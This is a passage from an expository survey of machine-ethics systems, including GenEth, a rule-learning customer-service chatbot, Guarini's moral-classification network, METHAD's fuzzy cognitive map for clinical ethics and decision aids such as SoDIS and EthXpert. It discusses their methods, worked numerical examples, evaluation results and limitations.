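Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, criticize several systems because their researchers concentrate on choosing between actions, and either obtain the facts by very simple methods or supply them by hand. They also question the list of duties, since one duty, maintaining readiness, is mostly about the robot's battery, while another is about the patient's good in general. They think researchers don't yet understand what makes something a suitable feature. In GenEth, the ethicist decides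 which features are suitable. She can learn from a contradiction that a feature is missing, but not that two of her features overlap.

Sorting actions also requires that if action A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define such preferences, but its form does not guarantee them. Under the six-case driving principle, suppose that three actions score as follows on lane, autonomy and harm, with no differences on the other duties: A (0, −1, −1), B (−1, 1, 1) and C (0, 1, 0). A ties with B and B ties with C, yet C is better than A. A sorting program could then produce a different order depending on which actions it compared first. The problem does not arise in the driving example, where drivers have only two options, but a robot with six options needs a principle that someone has checked for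 this inconsistency.

### Rules for a company's code of conduct

*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) applies rule learning to the problem McLaren faced with the engineers' code. Companies' codes of conduct for customer service require honesty, confidentiality or empathy, but don't explain what these mean in a particular conversation. McLaren kept the Board's applications of the engineers' code as cases, whereas Dyoub and colleagues want a chatbot to learn the missing intermediate rules.

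Their chatbot starts with a few hand-written rules, for example that giving a customer incorrect information is unethical. A trainer types in customers' questions and possible answers, and labels each answer as ethical or unethical. The system translates the text into facts, and a learning program called ILED revises the rules as each example arrives.

In the published example, the first answer promotes a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer labels it unethical. From this one example, the program forms a rule that every answer is unethical. The second answer has supporting evidence and is acceptable, so the program narrows the rule to answers without evidence. Another unethical answer is that the customer will become fat without the product, which exploits her emotions and spreads a false belief. The next answer appeals to emotion without spreading a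 false belief, and the trainer accepts it. The program then adds a second rule that spreading a false belief is unethical.

After the sixth example, the program narrows the second rule to answers that both spread a false belief and exploit emotions. The example as printed doesn't justify this change, because it is another unethical answer that the wider rule already covered. The narrower rule would also permit a calmly stated falsehood, unless another rule covered it. A trainer could notice this by reading the rules. Dyoub and colleagues prefer this kind of learning to statistical methods mainly because its rules can be read and it needs few examples.

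The chatbot evaluates one answer at a time, and its facts have no degrees. This makes it simpler to train than GenEth, but it can't represent a conflict in which honesty would require one answer and confidentiality another, and the better answer depends on how much is at stake. Dyoub and colleagues tried the method only on a small set of examples and left testing in real conversations for later. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) makes the approach part of a system that monitors conversations and learns a new rule when none of its rules fits.

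*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* recommends that ethicists approve any rules a machine generates. This is weaker than the Andersons' requirement, because ethicists can approve a rule without first agreeing on the cases behind it.

### Deciding only where ethicists agree

The Andersons defend their method by proposing to limit machines to decisions on which ethicists agree. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they don't expect this restriction to rule out much, because they think people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. The results of the Ethical Turing Test give this some support, since the ethicists disagreed most about what a human doctor should do.

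How much the restriction rules out depends on what counts as a consensus. The Andersons accept a majority of their five ethicists, and by that standard GenEth could decide all 28 dilemmas. If consensus requires unanimity, GenEth would have to leave 11 of them undecided, even though the team had already considered most of the test cases settled.

Hooker and Kim object that a machine may face situations in which it has to choose, because "not making a choice is itself a choice". In the driving example, if ethicists disagree about whether the car should take over and the car therefore does nothing, it has left the driver in control, which is one of the two disputed options. Susan Anderson says in the interview that all of a machine's actions, however trivial, should fall under its principle, so even waiting in a corner is a choice the eldercare robot has to justify.

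In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons recommend keeping a human involved in cases where there is no agreement on the ethics. This works for an advisory program, which can describe the disagreement and leave the decision to the user. It also works when a designer foresees the disagreement and decides not to automate the task. It works less well once the machine is running because, as Byford points out in the same paper, people in many domains, including driving, cannot react fast enough to make a considered decision.

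Susan and Michael Anderson used to think that machines should not act autonomously where they would have to make life-and-death decisions, because such decisions are controversial. By the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson had made an exception for driverless cars. She argues that everyone agrees causing the least harm is a central concern, and that driverless cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. To make the cars acceptable to the public, she would let people vote on what a car should do when someone may die, and adopt the majority's view.

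The argument for having the cars at all is strong, but it doesn't show that the majority is right about whom a car should protect. She adds that humans would still be making the life-and-death decisions, because they give the cars their rules. The same is true of every principle GenEth has learned, so if that were enough, the original restriction would have had no purpose.

The restriction is easier to defend for GenEth's other use, as an aid to ethicists. Anderson and Anderson say that when ethicists disagree, the program can show whether they see different features in a case, assign them different degrees or weigh them differently. They don't report testing this. A simple test would be to have two ethicists who disagree about treatment refusals each train a copy of the program on the same stories, and then compare the resulting features, scores and principles.

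## Learning numerical weights from cases: neural networks and METHAD

MedEthEx and GenEth turn ethicists' judgments into a rule that people can read. A program can also learn from judged cases without forming a rule, by adjusting the many numbers in a formula, called weights, until the formula's output for each training case is close to the human judgment. The philosopher Marcello Guarini did this in 2006 with an artificial neural network, mainly to study how moral reasoning works. In 2022, a team in Munich used a related method to build METHAD, which advises on clinical ethics cases.

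### Jack and Jill

A neural network consists of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the connection weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Guarini's first network learned from 22 short cases. For example, it was trained to classify Jack killing Jill as permissible if innocent lives are saved, but not if Jack makes a lot of money. Wallach (2007) reports in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that the network was relatively good at classifying another 38 cases. However, it could become biased if the cases in which Jack acted did not exactly match those in which Jill did.

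*Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), also by Guarini, describes a larger network. The network's vocabulary consists of Jack and Jill, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Each phrase has a unique code of eight numbers, and the network receives a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, 24 hidden units combine the new code with a copy of their previous values, which works as a short-term memory. A single output unit classifies the case, with a target of 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible.

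Guarini trained the network in two ways. One gave it a target only at the end of each case, and the other also gave it targets for parts of the description. The second was always faster, and it sometimes succeeded where the first failed completely.

The network had 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Guarini concentrates on a group of cases based on a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up to find that someone has connected you to a famous violinist, who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compared this to pregnancy resulting from rape. The training set contained four cases of allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden, which Guarini labelled permissible, and four of killing for the same reason, which he labelled impermissible. The test set had 33 of each, and the network's classifications matched his labels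 in all 66.

### Finding out what the network had learned

If every memory unit feeds every hidden unit, the network has 792 connections. None of them represents an idea such as killing, so Guarini had to experiment on the network.

He first entered "Jack kills Jill" with no motive or consequence, and the network classified it as impermissible. He then replaced the action with a code the network had never received, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from an imposed burden. The network classified this as permissible. The obvious interpretation is that killing counts against an action, freedom from a burden counts for it, and killing outweighs freedom when both are present. The second test is weaker than the first because an unfamiliar code is still a set of numbers that affects the hidden units. It would need a control, such as the same code followed by a consequence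 that should make no difference.

Guarini also looked at the hidden units. Their 24 values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, where one can measure how close it is to the permissible and impermissible cases. He used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how a group of points is spread out:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the case, μ is the centre of the group and S is the covariance matrix, which describes the group's spread. By this measure, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases, although the network classified it as impermissible. Guarini's explanation is that freedom outweighs killing in the weights leading into the hidden units, while the reverse is true of the weights leading out of them.

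People sometimes notice a similar mismatch in their own judgments. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong even after rape may see how much it resembles disconnecting the violinist, and begin to reconsider. Guarini suggests that a larger system could also use the mismatch to prompt reconsideration. But the mismatch doesn't show whether the classification or the resemblance is mistaken, and he accepts that a different measure of distance might give a different result.

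### Can moral judgment do without principles?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), generalists think that morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this. Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini's network gives this suggestion some support, because it classified new cases without being given a moral rule.

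Guarini replies that this excludes only one kind of principle. A *total standard* settles the matter by itself. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jack killed Jill, then Jack did wrong, whatever else is true. A *contributory standard*, much like one of Ross's prima facie duties, fixes only the direction in which a feature counts, and how much it counts can depend on the rest of the case. For example, planning may make a bank robber's killings worse, but in a just war it may make killing less bad by keeping it under control.

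He argues that the network's hidden units are organised as if by contributory standards. He used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which points vary most. Along the main direction, adding features such as killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case one way, while adding features such as self-defence or relief from extreme suffering generally moved it the other way. This order would be hard to explain if killing to escape a burden counted only as an indivisible whole.

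His other arguments don't depend on this network. One is that if features had no general tendencies, a learner would have to memorise each case separately and could not judge new ones. Dancy can agree with this, because he allows features to have default tendencies that the context can reverse or cancel. Guarini answers with three cases in which a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave and everyone inside will die unless he moves. They have to kill him in the first case, wound him gravely in the second, and only ask him to make an effort in the third. The first case is more like the second than the third, even if all three actions are permissible. This makes sense if killing still counts against an action that is justified overall. If saving everyone cancelled the badness of killing, the first case should be as similar to the third as it is to the second.

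The cave argument seems stronger than the evidence from the network. Guarini chose the phrases and the labels, and if he consistently treated revenge as a bad motive when labeling, a network that learns his labels well will probably do the same. A particularist expects reversals in more detailed cases than these.

Guarini warns that more complex systems may behave differently. He leaves room for a position between the two camps, in which features have strong tendencies but too many exceptions for anyone to list. In an earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to use, and a standard with that many exceptions would not be.

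### Revising one judgment

If Guarini came to accept Thomson's analogy and wanted killing to escape an imposed burden to count as permissible, he would have to relabel the four training cases and retrain the network. Because every case uses the same weights, retraining could also change verdicts on killing for money or in self-defence, and he would have to rerun the tests to find out. With a rule like GenEth's, he could find the alternative in the rule that gave the old verdict and see which cases had produced that alternative.

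People often revise a moral judgment by comparing two similar cases and asking what difference could justify treating them differently. Guarini thinks principles are important here because they help identify the relevant difference. According to Wallach, Guarini concluded that his first network could not produce a principle or a rationale for its classifications, and that a fuller artificial moral agent would need to. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), Guarini likewise holds that the network cannot offer reasons by itself.

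An outsider can partly make up for this by changing one phrase in a case at a time. If swapping the names Jack and Jill changes the verdict, the network has learned to treat a name as morally relevant. This test can show that a feature affects the output, but not whether the feature should affect it.

New concepts are even harder for the network to handle. Someone who learns what autonomy is may suddenly see that rape and slavery have something in common. Guarini points out that his network could not use the concept until someone had redescribed the relevant cases and retrained it, which is unlike this sudden human insight. The network also would not reveal that a concept was missing. Given two cases with the same encoding and opposite labels, GenEth reports a contradiction, whereas a network trained to minimise its error tends to output a value between the two labels.

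### METHAD's questions

METHAD's builders wanted a program that could learn from few cases and whose parts had meanings that ethicists could check. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) chose the principles of Beauchamp and Childress over approaches such as casuistry because the same factors recur in many types of case and are fairly easy to turn into numbers. They left out the principle of justice because countries disagree about how to distribute medical resources fairly, and they did not want to build in one country's answer. The user has to consider separately whether a treatment may be too expensive.

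The program asks for 20 pieces of information. Medical staff can enter them alone or together with the patient.

| Topic | What the user enters |
|---|---|
| Health | The patient's present condition and likely future without the treatment |
| Beneficence | Possible gains in length and quality of life, how likely they are, and which of the two the patient values more |
| Nonmaleficence | Possible losses in length and quality of life, how likely they are, and how willing the patient is to take the risk |
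| Autonomy | Whether the patient is of age, the patient's capacity to decide, how well any advance directive fits the situation, and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes |

Capacity has four levels, from "not capable" to "fully capable". This scale is finer than the yes-or-no judgment usual in hospitals, but someone still has to decide which level fits the patient. The doctor of the depressed patient who fears electroconvulsive therapy would face much the same difficulty here as with MedEthEx.

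Besides refusals of treatment, METHAD's cases include parents' decisions for children, requests for futile treatment, and abortion. In each case, it recommends for or against a medical intervention, so it can't help with questions such as whether to tell a patient's family about a diagnosis.

### How a fuzzy cognitive map works

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts joined by weighted causal links. *The Use of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Learning and Development* (2020) traces such maps to Bart Kosko in 1986. A positive link means more of one concept leads to more of another, and a negative link means it leads to less. METHAD has 21 concepts and 54 links. Some concepts are facts about the patient, others are principles, and one is the recommendation.

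At each step, every concept that has incoming links gets a new value:

new value of concept j = f(w₁ⱼa₁ + w₂ⱼa₂ + … + wₙⱼaₙ)

Here aᵢ is the current value of concept i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its link to concept j. The function f is S-shaped and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The steps continue until the values stop changing.

The following map is invented and much simpler than METHAD. A patient with full capacity refuses a treatment that would save her life. The map has four concepts, *benefit*, *refusal*, *autonomy* and *treat*, with three invented weights:

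- benefit → treat: 0.6
- refusal → autonomy: 0.8
- autonomy → treat: −0.9

Let f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ˣ). Benefit and refusal are facts of the case, so they stay at 1.

| Step | Benefit | Refusal | Autonomy | Treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

In step 1, autonomy is still 0, so only the benefit affects the recommendation, which rises to f(0.6) = 0.95. In step 2, autonomy has its new value, and the recommendation falls to f(0.6 − 0.9 × 0.98) = 0.19. In METHAD, any value below 0.5 is advice against the intervention, so on that scale 0.19 is advice against treating her.

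Meier and colleagues show a similar curve for a competent patient who refuses a life-saving treatment. The recommendation first jumps because of the medical benefits, then falls once the refusal takes effect. In the small map, the jump occurs only because benefit is linked directly to the recommendation while refusal affects it through autonomy, so such a curve need not reflect deliberation.

### Learning the weights

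People originally used fuzzy cognitive maps mostly as expert systems, with weights based on experts' descriptions, according to *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022). In 2005, Stach and colleagues began to learn the weights with genetic algorithms, and METHAD also uses one. The algorithm generates many random sets of weights and checks how close the answers from each set are to the correct ones. It combines the best sets to make new ones, occasionally changes a weight at random, and repeats the process until the results are good enough or stop improving.

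The invented map can illustrate one such combination. Suppose the correct answer is 0 for the patient who refuses and 1 for a patient who accepts the same treatment. All three sets below use 0.8 for the link from refusal to autonomy.

| Set | Benefit → treat | Autonomy → treat | Patient refuses | Patient accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
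| C | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

Set A would lead to treatment for both patients, and set B to treatment for neither. Set C combines the first weight from A with the second from B, and gives the correct decision for both patients.

METHAD learned from 69 cases in published collections, including a casebook that Carson Strong co-wrote. Where the book recommended a solution, the team used it as the correct answer. Otherwise, the team's ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. METHAD's standard for a correct answer is therefore close to SIROCCO's, except that a committee's likely decision doesn't come with published reasoning, as the Board of Ethical Review's decisions do. The team also added variants of the cases with one value changed, to help the algorithm learn which factors matter.

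### Agreement with the ethicists

Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. They split the cases in three different ways and trained ten models for each split. On average, METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
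| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

A third of 69 is 23, so METHAD got about six cases wrong in a typical test. An output only has to fall on the same side of 0.5 as the ethicists' value to count as correct, so 0.55 is correct if they gave 1, while 0.45 is wrong if they gave 0.6.

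The figure for mental health comes from only three cases, so it is evidence of little except that METHAD had almost nothing to learn from. The result for pregnancy may have a different cause. The program judges at the level of the individual patient, but many of these dilemmas also concern a fetus. If so, more cases of the same kind would not fix the problem without a new question.

The overall 75% is hard to interpret because the article omits two details. It doesn't give the proportion of cases in which the ethicists approved the intervention, so we can't tell how well a program that always approved would have done. It also doesn't state whether the team kept variants of test cases out of the training set. If the training set included some, the test was easier than it seems. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, calls the figure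 good for a pilot study but far too low for clinical use. People also disagree about whether such a program should give advice at all.

### Why METHAD overrode competent refusals

METHAD made its worst mistake on the dilemma that MedEthEx had handled with four training cases. In cases where a fully competent patient refused a very beneficial treatment, such as a Jehovah's Witness refusing a blood transfusion, METHAD's output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer, which meant it leaned towards treating patients against their will.

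Meier explains that patients in the training cases usually wanted treatments with large benefits and small risks. Respecting autonomy and benefiting the patient therefore usually required the same decision, and too few patients refused treatment for the algorithm to learn that autonomy can override everything else.

The same thing can happen in the invented map. Set C has the smallest total error when there is one patient who refuses and one who accepts. But if three patients accept for each one who refuses, set A has a smaller total error than C (1.08 against 1.16), because it gives values closer to 1 for the patients who accept. An algorithm choosing between the two sets by total error would then pick A, whose weights override the refusal.

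MedEthEx avoids this problem because one clause of its rule accepts any fully autonomous refusal, whatever the other duties favour. A map can have the same effect only if the weight of autonomy is large enough to outweigh everything that could oppose it. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variants in which autonomy decides the case, and refusals now have the highest agreement in the table. This was a sensible repair, but it depended on recognising the mistake, which was easy because medical ethics textbooks discuss this example. An equally bad mistake about an unusual kind of case might go unnoticed.

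### What a user can inspect

| System | What a user can inspect | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx and GenEth | The conditions of the rule and the cases behind them | Judging whether the scores are right |
| Guarini's network | The classification, and the hidden values with statistical tools | Finding which feature mattered |
| METHAD | Named concepts, the weight of each link, and a curve for each case | Seeing the combined effect of 54 links |

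Meier and colleagues rejected rule learning partly because it treats statements as either true or false, while clinical ethics needs more nuance. This objection only partly applies to MedEthEx, which takes degrees of harm and benefit as input but returns a verdict without degrees. METHAD's score can flag a borderline case for more discussion.

Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, claim that the map is highly interpretable. Compared with Guarini's network, the claim is fair, because an ethicist can check that capacity strengthens autonomy and can ask the programmers to add a missing concept or link. But an ethicist who looked at set A would see autonomy correctly counting against treatment, and might well approve. The mistake is in the relative size of two weights, and it shows only when someone runs a case in which the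 two considerations conflict. Meier and colleagues describe their own discovery of the mistake in terms of METHAD's outputs, not its weights.

The map also gives a doctor no argument to repeat to a patient. Meier contrasts this with chatbots, which readily provide justifications that may not reflect how they reached their answers. His ideal tool would combine a precise score with a justification in words. That justification would be useful for checking the score only if the same process produced both.

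## Leading a professional through a decision procedure

METHAD turns a doctor's 20 answers into a recommendation. Other programs also ask a professional questions, but they leave the moral reasoning to the user and don't calculate a verdict from her answers. They set the order of the steps, prompt her for things she might forget, and store what she writes.

### The steps, and what happens without them

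Most versions of the procedure include something like the seven steps below. Several of the examples come from Harris (2004), in *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics*.

1. **Establish the facts.** Melissa has to report the lead level in her company's drinking water, and the legal limit is 1.0 part per billion. One test method gives 0.85 and another gives 1.23. If she skips this step, she may agonise about loyalty to her employer when she mainly needs to find out which method is more accurate.
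2. **List the people affected.** Anyone missing from this list will be missing from every later step. The easiest people to miss are those the professional never meets, such as the future tenants of a building.
3. **List the options.** Tom needs to get something through customs and doesn't want to pay the officer. If he considers only paying or abandoning the project, he won't ask whether someone more senior could clear the shipment.
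4. **Find the rules that apply.** Sally designs car fuel tanks, which by law must survive a "moderate impact" without catching fire. None caught fire in crashes at 35 miles per hour, but 20% did at 45. She could think carefully about acceptable risk and still break the law, if the government counts 45 as moderate.
5. **Compare the case with clear ones.** Without a comparison, people go by how a situation feels, and a present from a friendly supplier rarely feels like a bribe.
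6. **Decide.** An analysis that never reaches a decision favours whoever benefits from delay.
7. **Record the reasons.** Without a record, colleagues can't check the reasoning, and the user may remember better reasons than she had.

The order matters as well. A manager who decides first can easily go on to list only the people whose interests support the decision.

Harris adds that many disagreements that look moral are about facts. Two engineers may agree that they should build the safer of two designs but disagree about which one is safer, and more moral argument won't help them settle that.

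### Drawing a line between clear cases

Harris teaches the fifth step as *line drawing*, a simplified form of casuistry. The user picks one paradigm case of acceptable conduct and one of wrongdoing. She lists the features that distinguish the two cases and marks where her own case falls between them on each feature.

His example is Denise, an engineer who chooses the rivets for a large apartment building. She orders from ACME because its rivets are the best. The next day, an ACME representative gives her a $5,000 voucher for a technical forum in Jamaica, where about half the time is for classes and half for pleasure. The question is whether the trip is a bribe.

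| Feature | Clearly not a bribe | Clearly a bribe | Where Harris puts Denise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gift | $1 | $5,000 | Near the bribe end |
| Timing | After the decision | Before the decision | At the acceptable end |
| Reason for trip | Education | Pleasure | About the middle |
| Power to decide | Shared with others | Alone | Towards the bribe end |
| Quality of product | Best | Worst | Near the acceptable end |

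Some of these marks are surprising. The voucher is worth exactly $5,000 and Denise decides alone, so her mark should be at the far end on both features.

The user must also decide how much each feature matters, and Harris gives no formula for this. The choice can change the result, as a calculation that is not part of his method shows. On a scale from 0 (the acceptable end) to 1 (the bribe end), his five marks are roughly 0.8, 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1. With equal weights, the average is 0.42, slightly on the acceptable side. If the size of the gift counts three times as much as any other feature, the average is 0.53, slightly on the bribe side. If the timing counts three times as much, it is 0.30.

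Each weighting has some support. Denise had already ordered the rivets, so the trip can't have influenced that order. But Harris points out that other engineers may come to expect trips if they buy from ACME. He also separates the question of whether the trip is a bribe from whether she should go. She might decide that it isn't a bribe and still turn it down.

People can also disagree about which clear case to use. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering case study part 6* discusses Wayne, who compares releasing air traffic control software with a known flaw to selling cars with defective brakes. One could reply that brakes fail at random, while this flaw is predictable and a routine update can remove it. The case study then covers two possible objections to this reply. The differences may not matter, since in both situations someone knowingly releases a dangerous product, and software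 flaws may not be so predictable. Line drawing can't settle that dispute, but it requires Wayne and his critics to name the feature they disagree about.

### Ethos

Donald Searing's Ethos, a program used mainly by engineering students, accompanied *Engineering Ethics*, the 1995 textbook by Harris, Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins. Searing called the underlying method HARPS. According to McLaren's *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, Ethos came with a few ready-made dilemmas, illustrated with video clips and interviews. It divided the work into three stages: framing the problem, outlining the alternatives and evaluating them. It also recorded the user's decisions at each stage for later review.

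The sequence assumes that a good moral decision resembles a good engineering decision, in which the engineer specifies the problem, generates designs and compares them. This approach probably appealed to engineers, and it discourages them from defending the first solution they think of. But the result depends heavily on how the problem is framed. If Denise frames hers as whether company policy allows the trip, she may evaluate her alternatives perfectly and never consider how other suppliers will see the trip.

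Builders of other course software ran classroom trials, but Searing does not seem to have published one for Ethos.

### Pairing tasks with people

The Software Development Impact Statement, or SoDIS, is for teams planning a software project. According to *A History of Social Impact Analysis*, the idea of such a statement goes back to a 1990 address by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who modeled it on the environmental impact statement. *Responsible Risk Assessment with Software Development* (Gotterbarn and Rogerson, 2005) describes a process and a program for producing one.

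They think ordinary risk analysis is too narrow because it concentrates on whether a project will be late, go over budget or fail to work as specified. It also tends to ignore people other than the developer and the customer. In SoDIS, the analyst lists the project's tasks and its stakeholders, meaning the people and groups it could affect. The program then takes her through structured questions that link a task to a stakeholder. When she sees a problem, she records it and considers changing the task or adding a new one.

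Suppose a team is writing software that schedules ambulances. One task is to estimate journey times from last year's records, and one group of stakeholders is people in a new housing estate. One question might be whether this task could harm these people. It could, because the records contain no journeys to the estate, so the team adds a task to collect some. The team didn't need a moral theory to see this, but without the question they might not have considered the estate and the records together.

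The questions contain most of the ethical content. They direct attention to known causes of moral problems, which helps an inexperienced analyst but could cause unfamiliar kinds of problems to be missed. They also come from a particular culture. In *Developing Software in Bicultural Context*, Gotterbarn (2006) used SoDIS to examine a project for the Māori of New Zealand and explored tensions between a Māori worldview and the values embedded in the process. One such tension might be that a form asking how a task affects each living stakeholder has no obvious place for duties to ancestors.

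Another limitation is that the analyst usually answers on behalf of the stakeholders. *Extending the SoDIS Process* proposes changes to the method and notes that a supporting tool did not give stakeholders shared access. The residents of the estate might have told the team that ambulances can't find their street, a risk the team could not have inferred from a list of tasks.

Gotterbarn and Rogerson report using SoDIS in several fields and on several continents. They regard its successes as strong evidence that narrow project objectives are a root cause of failure in information technology. The successes suggest that teams can use the process on real projects. Showing that it prevented failures would require a comparison with similar teams that didn't use it, because a team that volunteers for an extra ethical analysis is probably more careful than most.

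### EthXpert

EthXpert comes from a project that began at Uppsala University in Sweden in 2007. The university's *Ethical Competence for Decision Makers and Organizations* defines ethical competence by how well people and groups solve problems, regardless of their values. EthXpert's builders took this idea from the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who distinguished autonomous moral thinking, in which people reason for themselves, from heteronomous thinking, in which they follow authority or habit.

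Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju, in *Computer Aided Ethical IT Systems Design*, describe three steps, which the user repeats as often as she likes:

1. Draw a network of all the stakeholders and the relations between them.
2. Note how each stakeholder's interests affect the other stakeholders.
3. Use these notes to work out how each possible solution would affect everyone.

EthXpert is for anyone with an ethical problem, although the published trials concerned the design of information technology. It has no list of typical moral problems, because its builders think such a list would narrow the user's view. It also makes no comparison with moral theories. Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju contrast EthXpert with ETHOS, a program they credit to a 2004 paper by Mancherjee and Sodan, not to Searing. Its user rates the alternatives numerically according to ethical theories. They worry that a user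 who gets a result this way will feel that she has finished when she hasn't, whereas in EthXpert she has to decide when to stop.

The thesis *Let us be philosophers!* states that the tool makes no moral claims. This is true of the tool's output but less true of its steps, because a user who works only with interests will find it easier to record that a decision hurts someone than that it breaks a promise to someone who has died.

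In the trials, groups used EthXpert to extend analyses they had already made and identified additional stakeholders and interests. Many noticed shortcomings in their earlier work, and almost all participants thought the procedure suited its purpose, though some criticised the interface. Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju give no numbers. The trials also had no comparison group, and people who return to a problem usually notice something new even without software.

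### Harry and the lake

Another of Harris's cases shows what the three steps can add. Harry works for a manufacturer that employs half the people in Lake Pleasant, a town in a poor region. He discovers that the company is dumping possibly harmful chemicals into the lake, the town's main source of drinking water. Managers tell him that any other disposal method would cost so much that the plant would have to close. Harris describes a conflict between Harry's obligations to the citizens' health and to their economic welfare.

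This analysis is an illustration, not output from EthXpert. In the first step, Harry draws the company, its workers, the other residents, the local authorities and himself. He links the company to the workers through wages and to everyone in town through the water.

For the second step, he notes that the company's interest in cheap disposal puts everyone who drinks the water at risk. The workers' interest in their jobs gives them a reason to oppose an investigation, even though they drink the water too. The other residents' interest in safe water could lead to the workers losing their jobs.

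In the third step, he compares his options. While filling in the first two columns, he realises that he doesn't know how dangerous the chemicals are, and adds a third column.

| Stakeholder | Say nothing | Report it now | Get the water tested, then report any danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Keep their jobs and the risk | May lose their jobs, but the dumping may stop | Keep both until the result |
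| Other residents | Keep the risk and some indirect income | The dumping may stop, but the town may get poorer | Keep the risk until the result, then learn what it is |
| Company | Saves money, but faces worse trouble if people fall ill | May have to close | Has time to look for cheaper disposal |
| Harry | Keeps his job and shares the blame | May lose his job | May anger his managers |

The table divides Harris's "citizens" into two groups. The workers at least get wages for the risk. The other residents face the same risk for a much smaller benefit, and nobody has asked them. This makes silence harder to defend than it seemed when the citizens were treated as one group with both the jobs and the danger.

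But none of the three steps prompts Harry to look for rules. If he is an engineer, his profession's code requires him to hold public safety paramount, but he could finish the analysis without learning this. SIROCCO might have pointed him to that provision.

### Software agents as advisers

Robbins and Wallace (2007) planned more ambitious software for groups discussing an ethical problem. In McLaren's account, the software could act as an adviser, help run the discussion, coach participants in how they interact, and forecast what they would do.

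Forecasting requires a model of the participants, and Robbins and Wallace combined two existing ones. The theory of planned behaviour, from psychology, holds that people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The belief-desire-intention model, from AI, represents a software agent by its beliefs, its goals and the plan it has adopted. Such an agent might represent a junior engineer who thinks a design is unsafe but expects her colleagues to disapprove if she objects. If the agent predicts that she will keep quiet, the facilitator could ask for her opinion first.

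This design is based on the assumption that bad decisions often come from the way a group works, not only from gaps in its members' reasoning. That is plausible, and the other three tools do little to address it, although some of EthXpert's test groups valued being able to work on an analysis together. Forecasts are also risky, because a manager could use them to keep likely objectors out of the meeting.

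According to McLaren, nobody had implemented the full model. Robbins, Wallace and the philosopher Bill Puka had earlier built a much simpler set of web pages, with links to ethical theories and a basic "coach". In an experiment, its users thought of more alternatives than a comparison group. McLaren gives no figures for this result, which is evidence for the web pages and the coach but not for the agents.

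### Form-filling and ready-made decisions

A completed analysis can look much the same whether the user thought carefully or typed whatever would get her to the end. SoDIS is especially prone to this problem because it requires answers about every pairing of a task with a stakeholder. A project with 30 tasks and eight stakeholders has 240 pairs, and ten questions about each would mean 2,400 answers. Most will be "no", and an analyst who has typed "no" hundreds of times may not stop to think about a question that deserves it.

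People can also use the procedure to justify decisions they have already made. Denise could choose weights that make her trip acceptable, and Harry's manager could leave the other residents out of the network. Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju mention as an advantage that the finished document can serve as "vindication" of the user's choices. That protects dishonest users as well as honest ones, who may well need it.

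The builders' main answer is that the tools make people consider more stakeholders and more options. This is somewhat convincing, because someone who only wants to justify a decision has little reason to add people whose interests count against it. The record helps too, since a colleague who reads Denise's analysis can ask why the timing counts three times as much as the money. The Uppsala builders would add that EthXpert gives users no score or theory they could cite to justify a decision. But it also has no check to catch a user who stops after five minutes.

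A longer list is only an indirect sign of better thinking, because people can add stakeholders and options that make no difference. A more informative test would have users write down their preferred option before they start, then record how many change their minds and why. Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju don't report whether any of their groups changed a design.

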